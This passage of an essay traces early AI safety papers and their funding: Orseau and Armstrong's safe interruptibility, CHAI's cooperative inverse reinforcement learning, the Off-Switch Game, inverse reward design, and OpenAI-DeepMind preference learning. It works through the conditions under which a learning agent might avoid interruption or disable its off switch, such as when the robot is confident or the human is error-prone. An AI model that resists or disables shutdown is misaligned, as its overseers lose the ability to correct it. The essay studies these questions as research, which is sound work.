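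The proceedings record for Orseau and Armstrong's paper contains an abstract and a citation but no referees' reports, so it doesn't show why UAI accepted the paper. UAI also accepted at least two other theoretical papers that year from an overlapping group of authors. One was the game theory paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. The other was "Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments", by Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, whose title doesn't mention safety. It won Leike the best student paper award, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's review of 2016. The conference evidently had referees who liked this kind of mathematics, which could explain the acceptance, though the DeepMind or Oxford name may also have helped.

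### Who paid

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017, according to its update from early that year. The figures give only a rough idea of how unequal the partners were, because a purchase price is not a research budget. DeepMind could pay for Orseau's time without outside funding.

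Armstrong held the Alexander Tamas Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. Tamas is a German investor who founded the firm Vy Capital. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Alexander Tamas*, he was previously a partner at DST, another investment firm, where he led early investments in Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Airbnb. The profile lists the Oxford fellowship among several things he founded, along with a neuroscience institute at Imperial College.

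Dewey held a Tamas post before Armstrong did. The Oxford Martin School gave him that title in January 2015, when he had just helped Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark draft the research priorities published with FLI's open letter. Armstrong then had, or had recently had, a different funder. Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, introduced him in May 2014 as a James Martin research fellow. The university's case study dates his employment from August 2015, which may be when he changed posts. By the end of 2016 Owain Evans was also a research fellow of the Tamas initiative, although he had his own FLI grant. At an institute this small, more than one funder could easily pay for one person's time.

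The fellowship was a minor part of FHI's income. Sandberg gives a breakdown for 2005 to 2016:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million (2006–2012) and £1.2 million (2012–2014) | 60% |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million (2013–2016) | 20% |
| Private donors | £760,000 before 2016 | 20% |

The Martin School's money came originally from James Martin, its founding donor. Amlin's money paid for research that had little to do with AI, on whether insurers who all rely on the same catastrophe models could fail together. Sandberg also mentions £225,000 from an unnamed private donor to supplement the Martin School's programme on future technology between 2012 and 2014. Dewey held his Tamas fellowship in that programme, so the donor could have been Tamas, but Sandberg doesn't say so.

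The percentages seem to leave out the newer grants. Sandberg puts the FLI money for FHI's researchers at $1.8 million, which would exceed everything in the private donors' row. The institute's finances were changing quickly by the time the UAI paper came out. The Oxford Martin School's support had ended in 2015, according to the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). FLI money, a €2 million European grant on decisions under uncertainty, and a share of the Leverhulme centre replaced it. FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges during 2016. Open Philanthropy's first large grant, about £1.7 million, arrived in early 2017, too late to have contributed to the paper.

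In its early years FHI had taken on projects it considered less important because they paid the bills. A named fellowship from a donor who specifically wanted AI research mainly freed its holder from having to do such work. Sandberg writes that FHI's researchers also felt strong pressure to produce papers other academics would recognise. It is harder to say whether Armstrong would have written the paper without Tamas's funding. He had worked on the problem since before the first known date of his fellowship, and by late 2015 FHI had FLI money that could have paid him, though it was officially for a centre on policy.

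MIRI's part in the funding is the least clear. It gave Armstrong an affiliation and put the paper on its website, but mentioned no payment in its announcement.

### The big red button

The paper became famous for a phrase in its abstract, which says an operator may have to "press the big red button" to stop a harmful sequence of actions. MIRI announced the paper on 1 June 2016 and already described it as forthcoming at UAI. Business Insider published *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) on 3 June, FHI issued a press release on 6 June, and the conference opened on 25 June. The publicity came after the paper was accepted, so it can't have influenced the referees.

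Oxford and MIRI presented the same result differently. FHI's press release concentrated on practical uses. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth might carry it back to its starting point whenever it strays, and they wouldn't want it to learn to rely on being rescued. A company might want its delivery vehicles to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The release doesn't mention superintelligence. MIRI, writing for readers who already worried about superintelligence, explained the paper as a way to keep an advanced system from defending a mistaken goal. In the FHI release, Armstrong said there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community", and the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) repeated the remark.

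Most journalists focused on the threat of an AI apocalypse. eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Newsweek wrote that the paper's methods "could one day save the world". Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* called Bostrom an "A.I. doomsayer". Business Insider credited the paper to Orseau, Armstrong "and several others", although the two men were its only authors, but it did report their doubt about whether the method would work for every algorithm.

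The worst misreading was probably in Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch*, which said that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". The proofs require roughly the opposite while the agent is learning, since it must sometimes carry on after someone presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong showed that interruptions needn't teach an agent to avoid them, but somebody still has to build a button that works. MIRI (2016) told its newsletter readers that the coverage was "often hyperbolic" and listed seven of the outlets.

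The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) counted more than a hundred articles about the paper and reported that Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg had both pinned tweets about it to the top of their profiles. A published safety result was useful publicity for DeepMind. Its founders had reportedly made an AI ethics board a condition of selling to Google, but Google had never said who sat on the board.

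Oxford also cited the paper in a case study meant to demonstrate the effects of its research outside academia. The university used it as evidence that DeepMind valued FHI's work, quoting Orseau's remark that it had been "a real pleasure to work with Stuart". This is weak evidence, because the remark comes from FHI's own press release, where co-authors tend to be polite about each other.

### What the collaboration led to

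The seminars that followed are better evidence that DeepMind took the partnership seriously. By the end of 2016, researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting weekly and holding a monthly seminar on technical safety, alternately in Oxford and London. At one seminar, Orseau outlined his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of the Berkeley group's new paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The monthly seminars were still running in early 2017, when Armstrong was extending the work on interruptions. FHI had hired Leike as a machine learning researcher in 2016, but he moved to DeepMind within months and stayed on at FHI as an associate.

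El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote a follow-up on several agents learning at once. A reading group in Cambridge later discussed the two papers together, as announced in talks.cam's *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Orseau and Armstrong published together again in 2020, when "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online", written with Leike and Legg, appeared at IJCAI, according to the *Armstrong, Stuart* page of ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers. In 2022 Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI to put his theoretical work into practice, according to EnSpire Oxford's *Dr Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI*.

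## Berkeley: the first papers, the new centre and its grant

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley submitted its first safety paper to NIPS in May 2016, more than three months before the grant for a new centre became public. The group published two more safety papers in 2017, after the centre had opened, and thanked the centre in both.

### What the grant can have paid for

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
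| 20 May | NIPS closes submissions |
| 9 June | The authors post *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a preprint |
| 5 July | They post a revised version |
| 17–22 July | NIPS authors reply to their reviews |
| 29 August | CHAI announces the grant |
| 27 October | Final texts are due |
| 5 December | The conference opens in Barcelona |

The submission deadline for NIPS 2016 was 20 May, according to both the *Call for Papers* (NIPS, 2016) and the conference calendar (NIPS, 2016). The organisers loosely called this the end of May but enforced it strictly (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, *The review process for NIPS 2016*, 2016). The grant therefore came too late to pay for the research. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity recommendation for wealthy donors, cites Open Philanthropy's grant page with an earlier date, 23 May 2016. That may be the day somebody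 first drafted the page, and it is still three days after the deadline.

Russell may have expected the grant before it was awarded. Open Philanthropy had talked with him several times about supporting his work, and the talks about a centre became concrete after the funder decided, earlier in 2016, to make AI risk a priority for the year. An expected grant can encourage people to take up a subject, but it can't pay salaries until it arrives. At most, the grant could have paid for eight weeks of rewriting and perhaps the trip to Barcelona.

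The acknowledgements changed in the same period. In the July version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank only DARPA's Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery programme and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded Dylan Hadfield-Menell's graduate fellowship. This version must be close to what the referees read, because it still contains mistakes that one referee listed, such as "Kand" for "K, and" in the bibliography. The later version also thanks CHAI, FLI, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and a second US defence research source.

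The first Berkeley paper's acknowledgements in July oddly omit FLI, whose grant to Russell for almost exactly this research had officially started ten months earlier. The authors may have overlooked it, or the money may have reached Berkeley late, as FLI's payments to several teams seem to have done. They thanked two other funders, a military research agency and a public student fellowship. Neither had any connection to the small group of donors interested in AI risk, and FLI had told applicants to regard both as unlikely backers of the work it wanted.

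### A game with one informed player

The paper built on its authors' earlier work. Russell had helped invent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, and Pieter Abbeel had used it to train machines by demonstration. Anca Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that people understand its goal. Hadfield-Menell, the first author, was a doctoral student.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to give machines human goals. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to get the human what they want. The harder problem is that the standard method assumes the human acts as if no robot were there. A person who wanted the robot to learn quickly would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let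 it try.

They therefore described the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a parameter θ, which determines how much each outcome is worth to the human. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how likely the various values are.
2. At every step both players see the current situation, choose an action and then see what the other did.
3. Both score the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ.

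The human and the robot share a score, so both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although nobody has programmed in either behaviour.

Games of this general kind are extremely hard to solve when both cooperating players have private information, because the known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In the Berkeley game, θ is the only private information, which allowed the Berkeley researchers to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything. The number of states in the new problem is the number of situations times the number of possible values of θ. They also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current situation and its present beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history of the game.

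This is still a hard problem. The proof assumes that the human and robot can agree on a joint strategy before they start, and the authors acknowledged that real people might not follow one.

### Teaching and performing

The paper shows that an expert who simply does the task well is often a poor teacher. In its example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

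A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the middle of that range as its best guess, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, or 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

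She should make one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ) in total, while making one of each is worth 1 + 50 = 51. These are equal when θ = 41/92, which gives the lower limit, and by symmetry the upper limit is 51/92. If she were only performing the task, and not also teaching, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

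Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried the idea in a simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, then the robot drives itself. The expert human heads for the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The teaching human also visits other good spots. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, the researchers measured how much reward the robot lost by inferring the wrong goal. With three features on the map, the loss fell from 11.3 to 0.2 when the human taught. With ten features, it fell from 16.1 to 4.3.

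The advantage of teaching was only slightly larger with ten features (11.8) than with three (11.1), though the paper described it as especially large with ten. With ten features, the robot still had over a quarter of the original loss. A formula, rather than a person, chose the human's path in the simulation, so the results show that teaching would help this kind of robot, but not that people would actually teach this way.

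### Four lukewarm reviews

NIPS published four reviews, without scores, of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. That is fewer than the conference average of about six reported by von Luxburg and colleagues. To describe their confidence, all four referees chose the option that they had understood the paper "reasonably well".

One referee called the work novel and potentially useful but wanted an experiment with real data. The same referee mentioned a "coffee supplier" example, apparently confusing the coffee in the introduction with the office supplies. Another had a "quite mixed" opinion and liked the general framework, but found the proofs "a bit hand wavy" and the theoretical results "quite straightforward". A third did not think the theory was "particularly deep" and said the paper's value would depend on how realistic the model was.

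The fourth referee, the most hostile, found the problem interesting and the paper well written, but called its contribution "doubtful" in both technical quality and novelty. The referee also said that the proof that simplifies the game was "either wrong or not clear enough", and that the proof about expert demonstrations was mathematically unsound. NIPS had told authors that a wrong proof could be enough to reject a paper whatever its other merits. The area chairs presumably decided that the proofs were sound or that the authors could repair them.

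None of the referees mentions Berkeley, as one would expect when the conference hides authors' names. More surprisingly, none mentions long-term risk, even though the paper opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose operation we cannot interfere with and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the second paragraph. The closest any referee came was asking for the King Midas story to be explained more fully for readers who might not know it. The referees judged the paper as game theory and robotics, and the risk argument seems neither to have helped nor hurt it.

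This may partly reflect how NIPS sorted papers. The organisers' list of 62 subject areas included reinforcement learning, game theory, robotics, and privacy and security, but not safety, so authors had to present safety work as a contribution to another subject. Von Luxburg and colleagues compared the subjects of submitted and accepted papers and found no systematic bias for or against any area, but their comparison couldn't detect bias involving a subject that wasn't on the list.

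The reviews also make the acceptance look fairly close. NIPS never combined the referees' separate scores into one, so area chairs had no fixed threshold to apply. A chair could accept this paper if they cared most about originality, but could easily have rejected it if they cared most about proofs.

### The case for a centre

Open Philanthropy's $5,555,550 grant was for much more than one paper. Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a note congratulating Russell, that the grant would be the centre's primary funding.

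Open Philanthropy named seven co-investigators and collaborators:

- Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley
- Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell
- Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan

So three of the four people who wrote the NIPS paper were going to run the centre or help run it. The first of its possible topics was value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning, now using sources such as text and video. Others were how to give a machine goals that involve vague terms like "health", how human inconsistency affects what the machine can learn, and how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

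In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy relied on Russell's reputation and his concern about advanced AI, and said little about particular results. It thought he was more concerned than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. The only publication of his it mentioned was his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It did not cite *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though the preprint had been public for over two months.

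The rest of the case was about building a research field. A centre would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about AI safety and people to discuss it with, and some of them might then make it their career. Researchers who already worked on the subject could spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Its unfinished study of how philanthropists had built other fields suggested that new academic centres were very common in the successful cases. This is some evidence for the approach, but successful cases alone don't show how often a new centre achieves nothing. Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication, so it was unlikely to include doubts about the university.

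Open Philanthropy did explain carefully why Russell needed the money. It listed his other funding, for his own research and his students':

| Funder | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 |
| DARPA | $280,000 |
| Leverhulme Trust | $1,500,000 over ten years |

The Leverhulme money came to $150,000 a year, and Russell had committed most of the total or would soon. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The new grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of his first-year estimate but less than a sixth of the eventual one.

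Russell had also applied to the NSF for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Final proposals were not due until January 2017 and competition was stiff, so Open Philanthropy decided not to wait. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial support soon, and it thought a long commitment would help Russell recruit.

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not have announced a centre like this without substantial new money, so CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016 without the grant. The grant's effect on any of the papers is much less clear, because Russell's group had already written a NIPS paper without it.

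### Did the forecast come true?

Open Philanthropy was trying out numerical forecasts at the time so that it could later check its own judgement. For this grant, it recorded a 50 percent chance that, two years on, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers considered reasonably good.

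It doesn't seem to have published the result. The condition about reputation was almost certainly met by August 2018, because it required only one favourable adviser. Daniel Dewey, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, thought CHAI was helping the technical field to grow, according to Founders Pledge, which cites a 2017 set of donation suggestions by Open Philanthropy staff. Dewey later investigated further grants to CHAI on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Founders Pledge itself wrote, in about 2021, that CHAI's investigators had a "very strong reputation".

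That support is weaker than it looks. Founders Pledge called Open Philanthropy its research partner, deferred to Dewey as its expert and disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy. It took its praise of Russell as the most risk-focused of senior mainstream researchers from the 2016 grant page, which it cited in a footnote. It also said that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved that such systems necessarily defer to humans. The paper contains no such proof, and the group's next paper showed that such a robot will sometimes have good reason not to defer. CHAI clearly had a good reputation with its funders, but most of this evidence traces back to the same few people.

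The spending condition is harder to settle. If CHAI spent the 2016 grant evenly, it needed almost $900,000 a year from elsewhere to reach $2 million. Some of that was available from Russell's earlier grants. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy also began paying another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), to work with the centre, though it isn't clear whether money BERI spent on CHAI's behalf should count. The centre was certainly growing, and by about 2021 it had nine faculty investigators, roughly 25 doctoral students and a staff of five, but these figures come too late to show what it spent in 2018. The forecast could have gone either way, which is consistent with the 50 percent probability it was given.

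### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* applies the same kind of game to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. If the human always knows which it is and decides accordingly, the three choices are worth:

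- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. The human vetoes an action only when it would be harmful, so a veto doesn't set back the robot's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that whenever the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot calculates that the action could be either helpful or harmful.

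The best result in the workshop paper "Corrigibility" was a robot that was indifferent to whether anyone could switch it off. Whether a robot has a reason to keep its off switch depends on how it interprets a shutdown. If it treats the button being pressed as a random event, waiting for the human can't be better than choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. It can benefit from keeping the button if it treats a press as evidence about what the human wants.

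The argument weakens when people make mistakes, and the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human has to be. If the human in the example above makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. That is better than acting at once, which is worth 2, as long as the human errs less than 40 percent of the time. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot will ignore the switch if the human errs more than 5 percent of the time.

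Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler kind of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. The human lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here *e* is the usual mathematical constant, and β measures how unreliable the human is. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin toss. Assuming that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived its incentive to wait:

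σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot)

The first part is the benefit of learning from the human, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions had nothing to do with U. When the total is negative, the robot goes ahead on its own or switches itself off. According to the paper, this is not always a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

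Making a robot very uncertain is not a general solution either. In their simulations, a robot with more doubt than its information justified was easier to switch off but less useful, because it had no good way to choose what to propose. It lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference may reduce usefulness more as machines make more complicated decisions.

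The authors also pointed out a limitation of the model themselves, which is that the robot can learn more about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. This is probably the most important limitation for the long-term worry about very capable machines, since they would have many ways to learn about people.

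IJCAI did not publish its referees' reports, so there is no record like the one for the NIPS papers.

### "Inverse Reward Design"

Smitha Milli, also at Berkeley, joined the original four authors on the group's next paper. Abbeel listed both OpenAI and Berkeley as affiliations, as he had in *The Off-Switch Game*, and he is the new paper's only link to OpenAI.

The paper begins with a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps with grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. The value her function gives lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes that value literally may drive straight into the lava.

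Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to ask what Alice could have meant, given the maps she had in mind. They assumed that a designer is more likely to write down a reward if it leads to good behaviour where she tests it. In symbols, the probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces in the test maps)

where β now measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then reasons backwards from the reward she wrote to the ones she may have intended. There was no lava on Alice's maps, so a reward that punishes lava heavily, one that ignores it and one that favours it would all have led to the same behaviour there. The robot has to treat them as equally good explanations of what she wrote. If it also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

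The full calculation is too slow because it means solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written. The paper tests two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats the behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it herself and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with a larger β corresponding to more of these imagined demonstrations.

They tested both on small maps that were 5 percent lava. Robots using either method entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort each square into one of the known terrain types, because it could mistake lava for the target. They also warned that a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold.

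The acknowledgements in the three Berkeley papers show how the funding changed:

| Paper and version | Acknowledged funders |
|---|---|
| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, July 2016 | DARPA; NSF fellowship |
| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, later version | Two US defence research sources; Berkeley Deep Drive; CHAI; FLI; NSF fellowship |
| The Off-Switch Game, 2017 | CHAI and Open Philanthropy; Berkeley Deep Drive; FLI; NSF faculty award; NSF fellowship |
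| Inverse Reward Design, 2017 | CHAI and Open Philanthropy; FLI; Air Force Office of Scientific Research; NSF fellowship |

Both 2017 papers name CHAI and Open Philanthropy together, probably because Open Philanthropy's money came through the centre, so counting them as two funders may count the same money twice. The faculty award was presumably Dragan's, since the NSF gives such awards to early-career academics and she was the only assistant professor among the authors. The NSF is the only funder in every row because it paid for Hadfield-Menell's fellowship throughout. Private money for AI safety became much more visible in 2017, but it added to public funding rather than replacing it.

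The three published reviews of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are much more favourable than those of the year before. One referee called the paper "novel, thought-provoking" and recommended acceptance, but made the familiar complaint that the experiments were toy problems. The same referee said it offered useful new perspectives on "the value alignment problem", a phrase that none of the 2016 referees had used. Another found it interesting, relevant to the real world and well written, but was confused by the drawing of how a robot might exploit a badly written reward.

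The remaining referee liked the idea but could not follow the mathematics. The referee called the explanation of how the robot reasons backwards "very confused" and thought the problem might lie at the core of the paper. After reading the authors' reply, the referee understood the argument much better and changed the score. Replies had seldom changed scores at NIPS the year before, so this one may have made a real difference.

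Again nobody mentions long-term risk or the authors' institutions. NIPS nevertheless gave Hadfield-Menell and colleagues one of its few talks. According to von Luxburg and colleagues, the 2016 programme chairs had used the talks partly to expose the audience to "novel and thought provoking ideas". If their successors had the same aim, the paper was a natural choice, since its idea can be explained in a minute and its experiments did not stand out for their scale.

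### Money for CHAI since the launch

Open Philanthropy has continued to support the centre, partly through the university and partly through BERI, which hires people and buys equipment for it:

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs, over two years |
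| Probably November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers and other support, over two years |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| Probably February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| Later | BERI | $1,050,000 | Interns' stipends, software and computing, over two years |

The 2019 supplement was small, and Open Philanthropy described it as an addition to the launch grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) dates it to November. The renewal was more important because, at $2.4 million a year, it more than doubled the launch grant's annual rate. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) gives its purpose as more research and student training on the potential risks of advanced AI.

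Some of these amounts grew after the award. Good Ventures updated the renewal figure in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* listed Open Philanthropy's total as just over $17.1 million in June 2022. Subtracting the two earlier university grants leaves about $11.35 million for the renewal, so the update probably added about $600,000. The grant for interns started at $500,000, according to Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists the higher figure, with an update in May 2025.

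The grants through BERI paid for things that a research group needs but a professor may find hard to arrange inside a university. According to Open Philanthropy, one grant paid for researchers on BERI's own staff, and another gave CHAI its own computing cluster, with someone to look after it, instead of relying on shared machines. None of the three 2016 and 2017 papers needed much computing, so the cluster suggests that the centre's research had moved closer to the rest of machine learning.

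Other private donors gave far less. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $120,000, according to EA Forum. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 percent of the money from donors motivated by AI risk. These totals omit government grants and the Leverhulme money, so they exaggerate the centre's dependence on a single funder. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) lists $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 from other donors, together less than 1 percent of what the renewal provided in a year.

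## OpenAI and DeepMind: learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* came from OpenAI and DeepMind, which were competing to build the most capable AI. It is the only one of the five papers whose experiments involved training large neural networks, so it is the best evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could contribute besides prestige.

### How two rivals came to write one paper

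The idea came from the OpenAI side. Paul Christiano, the first author, joined OpenAI after a doctorate in learning theory, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. He had been writing since 2015 about training machines on people's judgements of the machines' behaviour. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, because reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than anyone could collect.

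Christiano began working on the problem when he started full time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered generating the feedback with a program, which would have been enough to show that the method could work with a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive. Amodei led OpenAI's safety research and had previously worked at Google and on speech recognition at Baidu, according to Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*.

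The third OpenAI author was Tom Brown. The preprint gives only a private email address for him, but the proceedings list him at Google Brain, with a note that he did the work at OpenAI. The other three authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, were at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. Each laboratory thus supplied three authors, but by publication four of the six worked for Google or its sister company DeepMind.

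It is less clear how DeepMind got involved. Christiano has described how the project started but not who approached whom, and neither laboratory said in its announcement who ran which experiments. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has usually supervised it. Christiano was first and Amodei last, both at OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI led the project.

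Both laboratories gave public reasons for working together. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, wrote that safety research had to be open and collaborative so that good practices would spread. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), published a day later, said that the two organisations planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. They probably had more practical reasons too. Few people worked on the subject at either laboratory, and neither had a product in 2017 that depended on the method, so they had little to lose by sharing it.

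The project took less than six months. Christiano started full time in 2017, and the laboratories announced the results on 12 and 13 June that year. Leike had thought they would probably fail to make the method work well in the time they had.

DeepMind called the collaboration "ongoing", and it continued into 2018. That year Leike, Legg and Amodei wrote a second paper with Borja Ibarz, Tobias Pohlen and Geoffrey Irving, in which Atari agents learned from demonstrations as well as preferences. In November 2018, however, Leike, Martic, Legg and three others set out a research programme for the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and none of the OpenAI authors took part. By the end of 2019 Leike was describing the two laboratories' work as related but separate, with OpenAI concentrating on systems that answer questions and DeepMind more interested in agents that act in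 the world.

After that, the connection between the laboratories was more visible in staff moves than in joint papers. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

### DeepMind's safety team

The best first-hand description of the early team is Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). They published it in March 2018 but must have recorded it in 2017, because Leike calls the preferences paper recent and mentions that summer's public argument between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

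Leike said that the technical safety team was "very small" when he applied, and that DeepMind was just building it up. All three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him, which he thought was unusual. The team was still small after he joined, and it worked with both OpenAI and FHI, his previous employer.

The team could draw on many people beyond its own staff. DeepMind employed research engineers to build and tune models with the researchers, which left the researchers more time for ideas. Two well-known professors sat across from Leike in the open-plan office. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the field was so much shorter of qualified people than of money that he would not worry about putting more money in. The team wanted to hire more people who had doctorates in machine learning and also cared about safety, but there were not enough of them. Leike's employer could already pay for what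 he needed, however, and a nonprofit might have ranked the two shortages differently.

Leike had moved from theory to experiments. His doctorate was about AIXI, the universal agent that also interested Orseau, and he went to FHI to do more theory. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said that DeepMind's Atari results and the AlphaGo match had persuaded him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. There was very little theory about why it worked, so he thought it made more sense to experiment with existing agents.

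The rest of the team's early work also used experiments. Fortune (2017) reported in December on tests that DeepMind had designed for learning agents. The tests measured whether people could turn an agent off, whether it caused unintended side effects, and whether it could adapt to conditions that differed from training. Two years later the technical team had three parts. One modelled the incentives agents might have, another analysed how existing agents made decisions, and Leike's group worked on learning rewards from people. DeepMind also had separate teams for ethics research and policy.

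### Learning a reward from choices

Christiano and his co-authors wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily describe in code or demonstrate. A person who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. In principle the person could score every movement, but an agent may need thousands of hours of practice and nobody could watch it all. The method instead trains a second neural network, the reward predictor, to estimate what the person would like:

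1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, and the program picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches both and marks the left one as better, the right one as better, or the two as equally good. If the person can't tell, the program discards the pair.
3. The reward predictor adjusts its estimates to fit all the choices made so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The agent's behaviour changes, which supplies new clips.

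All of this goes on at the same time, so the person keeps judging the agent as it improves.

The predictor gives a reward to each moment in a clip, and the program adds these up. If the totals for the two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

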